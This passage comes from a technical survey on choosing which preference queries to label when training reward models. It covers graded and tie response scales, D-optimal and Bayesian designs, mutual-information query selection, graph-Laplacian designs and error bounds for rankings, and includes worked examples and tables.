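With two replies, this weight is p(1−p). Splitting a category in two always lowers the sum of cubes, so under this model a finer scale never loses information. As the scale becomes infinitely fine, every p_k shrinks to zero and the weight approaches 1/3 for every u. Each reply then gives as much information as a numerical report with a noise variance of 3.

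For two equally good answers, a finer scale gives only a modest gain. A tie option that people use a third of the time raises the weight from 1/4 to 8/27, or by 19%, and no scale can raise it by more than 33%. Counting bits would suggest a much larger gain. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a label with r categories can carry up to log₂ r bits, compared with one bit for a preference. Seven categories could therefore carry up to 2.8 bits, but when the answers are equally good, most of the extra detail reflects noise.

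The gain is much larger when one answer is clearly better. The table below gives the outcome weight for five response formats. The tie option has thresholds at ±0.69, so people choose it a third of the time when u = 0. The narrow seven-point scale's thresholds make all seven replies equally likely when u = 0, so "much better" starts at a perceived difference of 1.8. The wide seven-point scale has thresholds at ±0.5, ±2 and ±4.

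| Reward difference u | Binary | With a tie option | Seven points, narrow | Seven points, wide | Infinitely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.089 | 0.273 | 0.333 |

At u = 4, the wide scale gives about 15 times as much information as a binary choice. The narrow scale gives only 5 times as much, because 90% of people choose "much better" and their replies don't distinguish a difference of 4 from a difference of 5. Threshold placement can therefore matter more than the number of categories. A developer who expects many lopsided pairs can get more information by reserving the top category for very large differences, and loses little on even pairs.

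### The three answers on a graded scale

Let θ = (2,2) again, so that A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. With binary replies, the best design gave no labels to A against C. That pair gets labels only if its outcome weight is more than half the weight of either of the other two pairs.

| Format | Weight on AB and BC | Weight on AC | Best share for AC | D-efficiency of equal thirds | Value of one reply in binary comparisons |
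|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0 | 77% | 1 |
| With a tie option | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0 | 79% | 1.6 |
| Seven points, narrow | 0.274 | 0.089 | 0 | 86% | 2.6 |
| Seven points, wide | 0.303 | 0.273 | 31% | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| Infinitely fine | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33% | 100% | 3.7 |

(The last column compares the best design for each format with the best binary design.)

With an infinitely fine scale, every pair has the same weight, so the unweighted determinant rule is exactly D-optimal and AC again gets a third of the budget. The wide seven-point scale comes very close to this. If reward differences can reach 4, the unweighted rule's guaranteed minimum D-efficiency rises from 7% with binary replies to 86% on the wide scale. A developer who collects well-spaced graded labels therefore has much less need to estimate θ before choosing queries.

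Developers have often reduced graded labels to binary ones before training. In the table's example, this discards at least two thirds of the information in replies on the wide scale.

### When the thresholds are unknown

These calculations assume that everyone uses the same thresholds and that the developer knows them. In practice, the developer has to estimate the thresholds along with θ, which increases the information matrix from d rows to d + J − 1.

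Estimating the thresholds can use up much of the information that the extra categories add. Suppose a developer offers a tie option but has to estimate the width of the tie band from comparisons of A with C alone. The effective weight for estimating u then falls from 0.034 to 0.020, barely more than the 0.018 of a binary choice. When the answers are equally good (u = 0) and the thresholds are symmetric, errors in the estimated width don't affect the estimate of u, and the share of ties directly shows how wide the band is. Including some evenly matched pairs is therefore an efficient way to calibrate the scale.

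Estimating the J − 1 thresholds probably loses little information about θ when the dataset is large and everyone shares one scale. It can reduce that information in at most J − 1 directions, which is six for a seven-point scale. With symmetric thresholds, the loss mostly affects the overall size of θ, which doesn't change the order of the answers. Thresholds that differ from person to person are more of a concern. Twenty annotators with separate seven-point scales would add 120 unknowns, six of which would have to be estimated from each person's labels.

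Unknown thresholds also change two standard facts about binary designs. The first is the minimum number of distinct queries. Yang and colleagues prove that when each setting produces a reply in one of J ordered categories, d + 1 settings can be enough to estimate all d + J − 1 unknowns, because the frequencies of the J replies at one setting can determine J − 1 quantities. In preference data with symmetric thresholds, d queries are enough. For example, comparing A with B and B with C would determine θ₁, θ₂ and the width of the tie band.

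The second is that a design with the minimum number of queries should divide the budget equally among them. This holds for binary replies but generally fails for three or more categories. With two features, three categories and three settings, Yang and colleagues show that the determinant is proportional to

w₁w₂w₃(v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃),

where w_i is the share of setting i, and v_i is its information about the thresholds divided by its outcome weight. For binary replies the bracket is absent and equal shares are best. With three categories, the settings that reveal more about the thresholds get larger shares.

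Yang and colleagues find the best shares with a "lift-one" algorithm. It changes one share at a time, scales the others so that the total stays at one, and keeps the value that maximises the determinant. As one share varies in this way, the determinant is a polynomial that can be determined from J evaluations. The algorithm stops when no change to a single share increases the determinant.

The gain over equal allocation depends on how strong the effects are. In a study of wine bitterness on a five-point scale, the experimenters' equal allocation was 99.9% efficient. Yang and colleagues calculate that its efficiency could fall to about 80% if the two effects were much stronger. In a study of odour in bioplastics, equal allocation over four settings was 79.7% efficient, and the best design dropped one setting. These figures treat the estimates from the original data as the true values, so they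 show what a second round of data collection could gain.

Another of their examples shows the risk of rounding. In an experiment on silicon wafers, the optimal design divided the runs among 100 of 729 possible settings, but the experimenters could do only 18 runs. Rounding the optimal shares to whole numbers of runs gave a design 86.1% as efficient as one that the algorithm found by searching over whole numbers from the start. The same problem can arise with preference data when a design includes more pairs than the developer can afford to label.

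*D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (Bu, Majumdar and Yang, 2019) extends these results to twelve models, which combine four ways of comparing categories with three assumptions about the weights. Equal allocation over a minimal set of queries is generally not optimal in these models either, except when each boundary between categories has its own full set of weights. In that case, each query must account for exactly J − 1 of the unknowns, so the determinant is a product of equal powers of the shares, and equal shares maximise it.

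The cumulative logit model above uses one θ for every boundary. This assumption, known as proportional odds, may not hold for preference data. For example, citing a source might be enough to make an answer "slightly better", but an answer might have to address the question to be "much better". Bu and colleagues mention a clinical trial with five ordered outcomes in which there was strong evidence against proportional odds. Giving each boundary its own weights would remove this assumption, but a seven-point scale would then have about six times as many weights to estimate.

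### Can a tie option lose information?

In the cumulative logit model, a tie option always adds information. A second common model of ties gives a different answer when rewards are equal. The Davidson model assigns the three replies probabilities in the proportions

e^(u/2) for the first answer, e^(−u/2) for the second, and ν for a tie,

where ν controls how often people declare ties. For a known ν, the outcome weight is the variance of the reply when we score the three outcomes ½, −½ and 0. At u = 0 this gives 1/4 multiplied by 2/(2 + ν). If people declare a tie a third of the time, ν = 1 and the weight falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The cumulative model gave 8/27 for the same share of ties.

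The two models differ in who uses the tie button. In the cumulative model, it attracts people who see little difference between the answers and would otherwise have been close to guessing, so the remaining choices are more reliable. For a reward difference of 1, the better answer wins 73% of forced choices but 79% of the choices people make when they can also declare a tie. In the Davidson model, it wins 73% in both cases, so the tie button only reduces the number of useful replies. A developer could test which model is closer to the truth by giving the button to half the annotators and comparing these percentages.

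The Davidson model is at a disadvantage only for fairly even pairs. With ν = 1, its weight is about the same as for a forced choice at u = 2, and more than twice as large at u = 4 (0.040 compared with 0.018). A tie between two answers of very different quality would be surprising, so the rarity of ties helps to show that the difference is large.

When all rewards are equal, a design that is D-optimal without ties is still D-optimal with them. Bush's *The Optimal Design of Choice Experiments that Incorporate Ties* uses a generalised Davidson model, in which people choose from several options and may declare any subset of them tied. In this model, the information about θ at equal rewards is the ordinary multinomial logit matrix multiplied by a constant, and the information about the tie parameter ν does not depend on the design. The constant can be well below one. In a choice among three options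 with ν = 0.5, 40% of replies would be ties and the information about θ would fall by about a third.

The best design does change when rewards are unequal, but Bush's simulations suggest caution about using it. They compared two designs, one with four choice sets that is optimal for equal rewards and one with two choice sets that is locally optimal for strong preferences. When preferences were strong, the large-sample formula gave the second design about 15% less variance per choice set. But in simulations with 150 respondents, the second design's variance for one of the two weights was more than three times what the formula predicted, and its overall advantage disappeared. Large-sample theory can be inaccurate for designs with few distinct queries and predictable replies.

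### Adjacent categories and the end-point result

The Davidson model for pairs belongs to a wider family of adjacent-categories models, in which the comparison between each reply and the next one up follows its own binary model. For this family, Dang, Yu and Sun prove in *D-Optimal Designs for Ordinal Response Experiments* that a design needs at least one more setting than there are features, that some D-optimal design uses at most p(p+1)/2 settings for p unknowns, and that a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz check still identifies the optimum.

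In one example, Dang and colleagues use a toxicity study that Yang and colleagues had analysed with a cumulative model. Mice received one of five doses of a chemical, and each fetus died, was malformed or developed normally. Yang and colleagues' best design gives 43% of the mice a dose of 250 and 57% a dose of 500, while Dang and colleagues' gives 48% a dose of 236 and 52% a dose of 500. The designs are similar, but the estimated efficiency of using all five doses equally is 53% under Yang and colleagues' model and 72% under Dang and colleagues' model. The choice of model had little effect on the best doses but a large effect on the predicted saving from using them. The similarity of the designs is encouraging for preference data, where nobody knows the exact form of the noise, although Dang and colleagues also give a simulated example in which the optimal design varies considerably with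 the assumed form.

*Optimal Designs for the Generalized Partial Credit Model* (Bürkner, Schwabe and Holling, 2018) examines which items in an educational test best measure a person's ability when each item has several ordered scores. It uses another adjacent-categories model, so the information in an item is again the variance of the score. This variance is largest when half the replies fall in the lowest category and half in the highest. The ideal item is therefore effectively binary, which might seem to count against graded scales. For a typical item with four categories, the variance of the ability estimate was about three to four times as large as for the ideal item.

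The theorem is about choosing items, so it doesn't imply that a developer should remove the middle options from a preference scale. In the ideal four-category item, the log-odds of the top category against the bottom one change three times as fast with ability as the log-odds between neighbouring categories. Such an item separates people exceptionally sharply, but taking the middle buttons away from an annotator would not make that person's judgements any sharper. Bürkner and colleagues note that no item with more than two categories meets the ideal exactly. The closest equivalent for preference data would be to look for pairs on which people are sharply divided between "much better" and "much worse", but no such pair exists if people reply according to the cumulative model.

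### Reward models trained on graded labels

Recent work on reward models has mainly studied how to train on graded labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier methods that adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. The first requires a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, the second gives stronger preferences more weight, and the third treats each label as a fixed probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better". The paper's own method instead fits the cumulative logit model, learning its thresholds together with the rewards and penalising large thresholds. Without the penalty, if the model predicts every label correctly, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds always improves the fit, so they grow without limit.

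Three language models were trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human comparisons on a seven-point scale, and tested on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average score in seven of the twelve comparisons. It usually beat the version with separate thresholds for each direction, which suggests that people use the two halves of the scale in much the same way.

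On one benchmark, the graded model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary binary Bradley–Terry model. The average reward gap on those errors was 0.5 for the graded model and 3.8 for the binary one. Part of this difference may reflect a smaller reward scale, since penalising the thresholds also holds down the rewards.

On held-out labels, the graded model predicted the exact category 30% of the time and came within one category 73% of the time. The exact category is hard to predict even for someone who knows θ. On the wide seven-point scale above, the most likely reply has a probability of only 0.26 at u = 0 and 0.50 at u = 4. Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training labels. Moving the labels by one category, even all of them, made almost no difference because the thresholds adjusted. This supports learning the thresholds from data, but the test did not include annotators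 with different scales.

Other studies also find benefits from richer labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compares binary, three-level, five-level and "oracle" labels and reports higher accuracy with finer ones, as expected from the outcome weights. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) fits a Bradley–Terry model with ties and reports gains, but leaves human-labelled datasets with ties to future work. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each possible rating of an answer. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to the training data changed the model's average score over four benchmarks by less than one point in either direction. Those labels mainly give the predicted ratings an absolute meaning, which comparisons alone can't provide.

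These studies change how a reward model learns from its labels but do not use optimal design to choose which answers to label. The closest example of choosing queries for graded replies is the robotics work by Li and colleagues, in which a person walks in a powered exoskeleton and labels each gait, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The person may also say whether the gait was better than the previous one. The algorithm picks the gait whose replies should reveal the most about the person's preferences, using mutual information instead of a determinant as the measure. It avoids gaits that the person would probably put in the lowest category.

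Li and colleagues tested the method on three people and four gait settings, with thresholds fixed in advance. They expected the labels to be noisier than the preferences, because people must remember every earlier gait to label consistently. The same concern applies to rating AI answers one at a time, but less to graded comparisons, where both answers are on the screen.

Applying determinant-based design to graded preferences would need little new theory. Mukherjee and colleagues note that their approach works for any response format that allows preferences to be learned by maximising a likelihood. A developer could fit the rewards and thresholds to the labels collected so far, predict the probability of each label for every candidate pair, and use (1 − Σp_k³)/3 in place of p(1−p) when calculating the determinant. HelpSteer3 would be a natural dataset for testing this, since its labels are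 already on a seven-point scale.

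## How can queries be chosen when their value depends on unknown preferences?

Outside linear models, the information matrix depends on θ, so a developer needs to know θ to find the best queries but has to learn it from the replies. A locally optimal design assumes one value of θ, and can be inefficient if that value is wrong. In the running example, A cites a source and addresses the question, B only addresses it, and C does neither. The best binary design for θ = (2,2) splits the labels between two comparisons, A with B and B with C. If people in fact dislike citations, so that θ = (−2,2), A and C have equal rewards and comparing them becomes very informative. The design leaves this pair out, and its D-efficiency is only 61%.

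Researchers in marketing, transport and health faced the same problem well before language models. They were designing discrete choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between products, journeys or treatments that differ in a few attributes. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) lists three standard remedies: assume that every option is equally attractive, assume particular non-zero weights, or average over a prior distribution for the weights. Statisticians have since added a form of averaging that takes less computation, and robotics researchers often replace the determinant with mutual information.

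### Four designs for an uncertain θ

Suppose the developer is sure that θ₂ = 2 but thinks θ₁ is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The table gives the best binary design under each remedy and its D-efficiency for both possible values of θ.

| Remedy | Quantity maximised | Shares for AB, BC, AC | If θ = (2,2) | If θ = (−2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | log det M(w, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 77% | 98% |
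| Best guess, here the prior mean (0,2) | log det M(w, E[θ]) | 44%, 28%, 28% | 79% | 95% |
| Bayesian D-optimality | E[log det M(w, θ)] | 39%, 39%, 22% | 85% | 92% |
| Expected weights | log det E[M(w, θ)] | 31%, 31%, 38% | 74% | 99% |

Assuming **equal rewards** for all items needs no data and little computation, and it gives the unweighted determinant rule whenever all queries have the same format and size. The assumption fails when preferences are strong. In *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022) simulated people choosing the best of three items from a pool of six, with rewards drawn from a normal distribution. They compared the locally optimal design with one that uses all 20 possible sets equally, which is optimal when rewards are equal.

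| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-efficiency of equal shares | 99% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Average number of sets in the optimal design | 20.0 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Real preferences are sometimes mild enough for the assumption to work. Röttger and colleagues also analysed 633 cricket matches among 13 teams, treating each match as a comparison. Under the estimated strengths, the best team would beat the worst about 80% of the time. A schedule in which every pair played equally often would have been 99% efficient for estimating the strengths, compared with 78% for the actual schedule.

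One approach is to choose queries using a best guess of θ and update the guess in rounds. Each guess takes a single optimisation, but the quality of the design depends on how accurate the guess is. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) compares six priors with the same mean in models with one experimental factor. For a Poisson model, the design that is optimal at the prior mean remains optimal under the concentrated priors but not under the diffuse ones.

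Updating the guess as replies arrive can correct a bad initial guess. In the example, each reply that prefers A to B multiplies the odds of θ₁ = 2 over θ₁ = −2 by e², or about 7.4, so three such replies give odds of about 400 to 1. Shen and colleagues' plug-in rule updates its guess after every batch of replies. The drawbacks are having to wait for each batch and the risk of relying too much on an early estimate. Such overreliance probably hurt the plug-in designs that Mukherjee and colleagues tested with 36 features. Bu and colleagues also suggest working in stages when no pilot data exist, but they leave open how best to divide the stages.

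Bayesian D-optimality averages the log determinant over a prior. This protects against the worst cases because the logarithm drops steeply as a determinant approaches zero. In the first table, the Bayesian design has the highest minimum efficiency. The criterion is still concave in the shares, so a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz check applies. A design is optimal if the prior average of p(1−p)zᵀM(w,θ)⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate pair.

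The average has no closed form, so Mao and colleagues approximate it with a weighted sum over selected values of θ. This is slower than using one guess because each value needs its own determinant. They also warn that a badly wrong prior can lead to a poor design, for example when respondents have opposite preferences and the prior does not allow for it.

**Expected weights.** Yang and colleagues recommend the EW design, a substitute that requires less computation because it averages the information matrix before taking the determinant. For binary replies, it replaces each pair's p(1−p) with its prior average. The rest of the calculation matches that of a locally optimal design, so the fast greedy methods for choosing pairs still work.

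In their odour study with three ordered categories, Yang and colleagues gave each of four unknown parameters a uniform prior. The EW design took 5.43 seconds to find, compared with 313 seconds for the Bayesian design, and the EW design was 99.99% as efficient on the Bayesian criterion. Across a grid of possible parameter values, each design's efficiency averaged 98.4% and never fell below 84.6%, while equal allocation averaged 86.7% and fell as low as 74.2%.

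The toy case shows how the shortcut can go wrong. The outcome weight for A against C is either 0.018 or 0.250. The average, 0.134, exceeds the 0.105 for the other two pairs, so the EW design gives AC the largest share, even though those labels have a one in two chance of being nearly worthless. The EW design is still 97% efficient on the Bayesian criterion, but equal thirds, which uses no prior, reaches 98%. Bu and colleagues also report that EW designs were less robust than Bayesian ones under uniform or independent normal priors. In ordinal models, independent priors for the thresholds can also assign probability to values in the wrong order.

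### Searching for a good set of questions

A choice experiment usually needs a short list of actual questions, and the number of possible options is large. Mao and colleagues consider six attributes with between two and six levels each, which give 2,160 possible options and about 2.3 million pairs. Instead of listing every pair, researchers usually search over the attributes with a coordinate-exchange algorithm:

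1. Start with a random set of questions.
2. Take one attribute of one option, try every level, and keep the level that gives the highest criterion.
3. Repeat for every attribute of every option until a complete pass changes nothing.
4. Run the search again from other random starts and keep the best result.

Because coordinate exchange accepts only improvements, each run stops at the nearest local optimum. Mao and colleagues instead use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design in order to escape. At each step it changes one randomly chosen attribute. If this changes the Bayesian criterion by Δ, the algorithm accepts the new design with probability

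min(1, exp(Δ/T)).

The "temperature" T starts at T₀, which is high enough that the algorithm accepts almost any change, and falls as T₀/(k+1), where k counts the steps. If the algorithm accepts nothing for 1,000 steps, it raises T to twice the value at which it found its best design.

With equal running time and 17 weights to estimate, simulated annealing found more efficient designs than coordinate exchange in every test. When preferences were strong and the prior was wide, designs from coordinate exchange were on average 96.4% as efficient as those from simulated annealing, and 94.2% in the worst case. The average was 99.5% when preferences were weak and the prior was narrow, and 98.6% for a real survey about graphs in the statistics program JMP. A better search therefore reduced the number of respondents needed by at most about 6% in these tests, whereas wrongly assuming equal rewards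 nearly doubled it in the most extreme simulations by Röttger and colleagues. A developer should probably improve the estimate of θ before improving the search.

The search also needs some adaptation for AI outputs. A survey designer can change only a product's price, but a developer has a pool of finished answers, so the natural exchange is to replace one whole answer in a query with another from the same pool.

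AI developers could also borrow practical features from choice experiments. In a partial-profile design, some attributes stay constant within each question so that people have less to compare. Mao and Kessels cite evidence that this reduced dropout by 30% and made choices 33% more consistent. They also design for several possible models at once, since researchers rarely know in advance which attributes interact. In one health survey, the planners allowed for 12 interaction weights, but only two pairs of attributes interacted significantly.

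The noise model can affect whether the chosen questions make sense. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that designs based on models with independent noise for each option can include questions whose options differ only in a quantitative attribute, such as price. People would answer these almost mechanically, but under the model, their answers are as noisy as for any other choice with the same difference in reward. Allowing the noise in similar options to be correlated led to more sensible designs. The same problem could arise when people compare two nearly identical answers from a language model.

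### Designs as graphs

Röttger and colleagues describe locally optimal designs geometrically for a fixed list of m items, each with its own reward. Each item is a point in a graph, and each comparison is a line between two points. A line's weight is the comparison's share of the budget times its outcome weight p(1−p). The information matrix is then the graph's Laplacian, whose diagonal entries are the total line weight at each point and whose other entries are the negative of the line weight between each pair of points.

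Only reward differences matter, so one row and the matching column are redundant. After removing them, Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem gives

det M = Σ over spanning trees of the product of the line weights in each tree.

A spanning tree is a set of m − 1 lines that connects every item without forming a loop. Items A, B and C have three spanning trees (AB with BC, AB with AC, and BC with AC), one for each term in their determinant.

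The design problem also has a dual form, in which the unknowns are the variances Γ_uv of the estimated reward differences. It looks for the covariance matrix with the largest determinant, subject to

p(1−p)Γ_uv ≤ m − 1 for every pair.

This constraint is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz check, and the largest determinant that satisfies it equals the smallest that any design can achieve. For best-of-several choices, the dual has one unknown for each pair of items instead of one for each possible set, so sets of five from ten items give 45 unknowns instead of 252. Finding the variances took 0.27 seconds on a laptop, but converting them into shares took another 49 seconds. The dual still has one constraint per set, so searching 17 trillion sets of ten would still be difficult.

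This account explains why good designs for Bradley–Terry comparisons leave out so many pairs. A design needs at least m − 1 different pairs to connect all the items. If a design with exactly that many is D-optimal, the pairs form a chain and receive equal shares. One reply has a noise variance of 1/(p(1−p)). The chain is optimal when, for every pair it leaves out, the variance of a direct comparison is at least the sum of the variances along the chain between the two items. In the toy case with θ = (2,2), comparing A with C directly has a noise variance of about 57, while the two steps through B total 19.

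If the rewards are evenly spaced, comparing only neighbours is best once each gap exceeds about 1.06, the same threshold as for A, B and C, however many items there are. This suggests that a public comparison site with rough ratings of its models should match each model mainly with its neighbours when the models are well separated. The rule does not carry over directly to answers that share features, because comparing one pair can provide information about many others.

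Röttger and colleagues also find exact formulas for many optimal designs. If every loop of four or more items in the graph has a shortcut across it, the best shares are ratios of polynomials in the exponentials of the rewards. They conjecture that optimal Bradley–Terry designs always have this structure, and give the first exact formula for a design that uses all ten pairs of five items.

### Choosing by mutual information

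Mutual information measures how much a reply y should reduce uncertainty about θ. For a given query it equals

I(y; θ) = H(y) − E_θ[H(y | θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the developer cannot predict the reply. The second is small when a person with any plausible θ would reply consistently. A good query therefore has a reply that is hard for the developer to predict but easy for the person to give.

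With the prior from the first table, comparing A with B yields 0.47 bits of information and comparing A with C yields 0.26 bits. Comparing B with C yields none, because the developer is already sure of θ₂. The Bayesian D-optimal design still gives that pair 39% of the labels, because it uses the prior to predict outcome weights but does not count the prior as information about θ. Adding the prior's precision matrix to M would bring the two approaches closer.

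They agree exactly for numerical reports when the distribution of θ is Gaussian. If its covariance is Σ and the noise variance is s², the mutual information of one query is

½ log(1 + zᵀΣz/s²),

which is half the gain in the log determinant. For other response formats, the agreement is approximate and improves as Σ shrinks. Mutual information is then about half the trace of Σ times the Fisher information matrix, or ½p(1−p)zᵀΣz for a binary reply.

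When the distribution of the reward difference is wide, the determinant formula can differ greatly from the mutual information, because a binary reply carries at most one bit but the formula can give a larger value. Suppose the reward difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mutual information is 0.14 bits, and the determinant formula gives 0.16. With a standard deviation of 10, the values are 0.81 and 2.35. The formula is therefore least reliable at the start of data collection, when the distribution is widest.

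Mutual information can be used with any response format that has a probability model. To estimate it, a program draws many values of θ, calculates the probability of every possible reply under each one, and averages over the draws. A seven-point scale requires seven probabilities per draw, and a best-of-K choice requires K. A ranking of five answers has 120 possible replies and a ranking of ten has 3.6 million, so long rankings need a further approximation.

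Robotics researchers have used this flexibility. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) selects ranking queries when the replies may come from several reward functions, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) applies the same criterion to graded answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also uses it to choose the response format at each step, either a demonstration or a comparison.

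#### Best-of-K questions in robotics

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares mutual information with volume removal, a popular rule for eliminating as many plausible values of θ as possible. Volume removal picks the query with the largest value of 1 − Σp̄², where the sum runs over the K options and p̄ is the probability of each choice averaged over θ. The paper proves that a query with K identical options achieves the maximum, although the reply would reveal nothing about θ. With two options the score equals 2p̄(1−p̄), so it ranks queries in the same order as entropy sampling.

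Questions chosen by mutual information led to faster reward learning than those chosen by volume removal in all four simulated control tasks. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the rewards learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also uses mutual information to choose questions, which refine rewards first learned from demonstrations.

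The method also gives a rule for when to stop. If each query has a cost in the same units as information, the developer stops when no query's expected gain exceeds its cost. Because returns diminish, a longer sequence of queries would not be worthwhile either. A developer could use the same calculation to compare a binary choice with a more costly ranking, but would first have to decide how much a bit of information is worth.

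### The cost of uncertainty in large reward models

Calculating mutual information requires samples from the distribution of θ given the replies so far. Sampling is manageable for a linear reward with a few features. For a neural network with a million weights, a full covariance matrix of the weights would have a trillion entries. Researchers therefore train several networks separately, treat only the last layer as uncertain, or use other approximations.

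Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the uncertainty to 200 directions. They first train the network on eight labelled pairs and record its weights during training. The directions in which these weights varied most become the columns of a matrix A, and the method describes every later network as

θ = Au + θ*,

where θ* holds the weights at the end of the initial training and u has 200 entries. After each reply, an extended Kalman filter updates a Gaussian distribution for u, using a linear approximation to the Bradley–Terry probability. The method then draws 100 values of u and picks the query with the highest mutual information.

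Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, the filter took an average of 12.1 minutes. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the whole network, took 354.6 minutes, and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer took 780.2. The filter was faster mainly because it processed each reply once, while the other methods reprocessed all earlier replies after every query. It also predicted preferences better than the Laplace approximation and about as well as the Monte Carlo method.

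Choosing the queries contributed little to this result. With the filter, selecting queries by mutual information was not significantly better than selecting them at random (p = 0.077). An ensemble of five networks gained much more from query selection but still predicted less well than the filter. The main achievement was estimating uncertainty better and with less computation, rather than greatly reducing the number of labels needed.

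Part of the reason may be that the filter assumes a constant noise variance instead of p(1−p), so the information it assigns to a reply grows with the square of the outcome weight. It therefore treats a comparison with no reward difference as about 200 times as informative as one with a reward difference of 4, when the true ratio is about 14.

The networks in the main experiments had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of large language models. For images, they used features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, and a developer could do the same with text embeddings. None of the methods they tested predicted crowdworkers' labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences among the annotators that a single Gaussian distribution cannot represent.

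## Is it better to ask for longer rankings or for more pairs?

A ranking of nine equally good answers gives about as much information as 12 binary comparisons. Yet the first error bounds for learning a reward from rankings grow with K, the number of answers ranked, as though longer rankings made the estimates worse. Lee and colleagues list three such bounds beside their own. In the table, T is the number of rankings, d is the number of features, and B is the maximum allowed length of θ. The bounds omit logarithmic factors.

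| Source | What the bound limits | Order of the bound | Change from K = 2 to K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward lost by picking the wrong answer | e^B · K² · √(d/T) | 20 times larger |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Prediction error | e^B · K³ · d/√T | 91 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Prediction error | e^B · K³ · d/√T | 91 times larger |
| Lee and colleagues, upper bound | Reward lost | d/√(KT) | 2.1 times smaller |
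| Lee and colleagues, lower bound | Reward lost | d/(K√T) | 4.5 times smaller |

According to the information calculation, the error should be about 3.5 times smaller with nine answers than with two. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so the bounds in the first three rows may be loose. Zhu and colleagues suspected this of theirs.

Some of the looseness comes from the lower limit on the information in a ranking, which a proof of this kind needs. Mukherjee and colleagues set this limit to a constant multiple of what one comparison of two random answers from the list would contribute if rewards were equal. In the proof, a ranking of any length therefore contributes no more information than a single comparison, so the result doesn't reflect the benefit of length. The additional growth with K presumably comes from the limit on the noise, which has to allow for errors in many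 pairs adding up. The step from K² to K³ appears to reflect a different measure of error, since Mukherjee and colleagues add up the squared errors over all K(K−1)/2 pairs in a list.

### Choosing sets by average uncertainty

Lee and colleagues get a bound that shrinks with K by analysing a new algorithm, M-AUPO. In each round a prompt arrives at random, the algorithm picks up to K of the N available answers, and a person ranks them. The algorithm scores a set S by

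f(S) = tr(H⁻¹ I_rank(S)) / (number of answers in S),

where H is the information collected so far and I_rank(S) is the Fisher information in a ranking of S at the current estimate of θ. The trace is the rate at which the new ranking would raise log det H. M-AUPO thus follows a determinant rule with outcome weights, except that it divides the gain by the number of answers a person has to read.

Finding the best set exactly is generally intractable, so the algorithm builds one greedily:

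1. Start with the pair that has the highest score.
2. Add the answer that raises the score most.
3. Stop at K answers, or earlier if every remaining answer would lower the score.

One version uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, so scoring a set requires averaging over possible rankings. The other uses rank-breaking both to learn θ and to score sets, and replaces the trace with the sum of p(1−p)zᵀH⁻¹z over all pairs in S. Both versions update θ by small gradient steps, which keeps the computation per round constant.

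The running example shows the effect of dividing by set size. Suppose H is the identity matrix and the current estimate is θ = 0. With rank-breaking, the pair A and C scores 0.25, adding B raises the score to 0.33, and all four answers score 0.50, so the algorithm shows all four. If the estimate is instead θ = (2,2), the best pair is B and E, which scores 0.25. Adding A or C would lower the score to 0.24, because people's replies about either are fairly predictable, so the algorithm asks only about B and E.

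### What the new bounds say

The proof starts from the pair made up of the truly best answer and the one the learner would pick. That pair is itself a possible set, so the chosen set must score at least as well. If the chosen set has K_t answers, the information gained in round t is at least K_t times the score of that pair. But the total gain over all rounds can't exceed roughly d, up to logarithms, so the uncertainty about the pair has to fall faster when the sets are large. Combining these facts gives an expected loss of at most order

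(d/T) · √(Σ 1/K_t),

where the sum runs over the T rounds. If every set has K answers, this is d/√(KT).

KT is the total number of answers people see. By this bound, 100 rankings of ten answers are as good as 500 pairs, so a developer who pays per answer gains nothing from longer lists. The information calculation is more favourable to longer lists. When all answers have equal rewards, 100 rankings of ten give about as much information as 1,400 pairs.

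Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a loss below order d/(K√T). When every set is full, this is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of √K, though they describe the two bounds as matching up to a factor of K. The lower bound is probably the loose one, because the information in a ranking grows at most in proportion to K, so the error should fall no faster than 1/√K.

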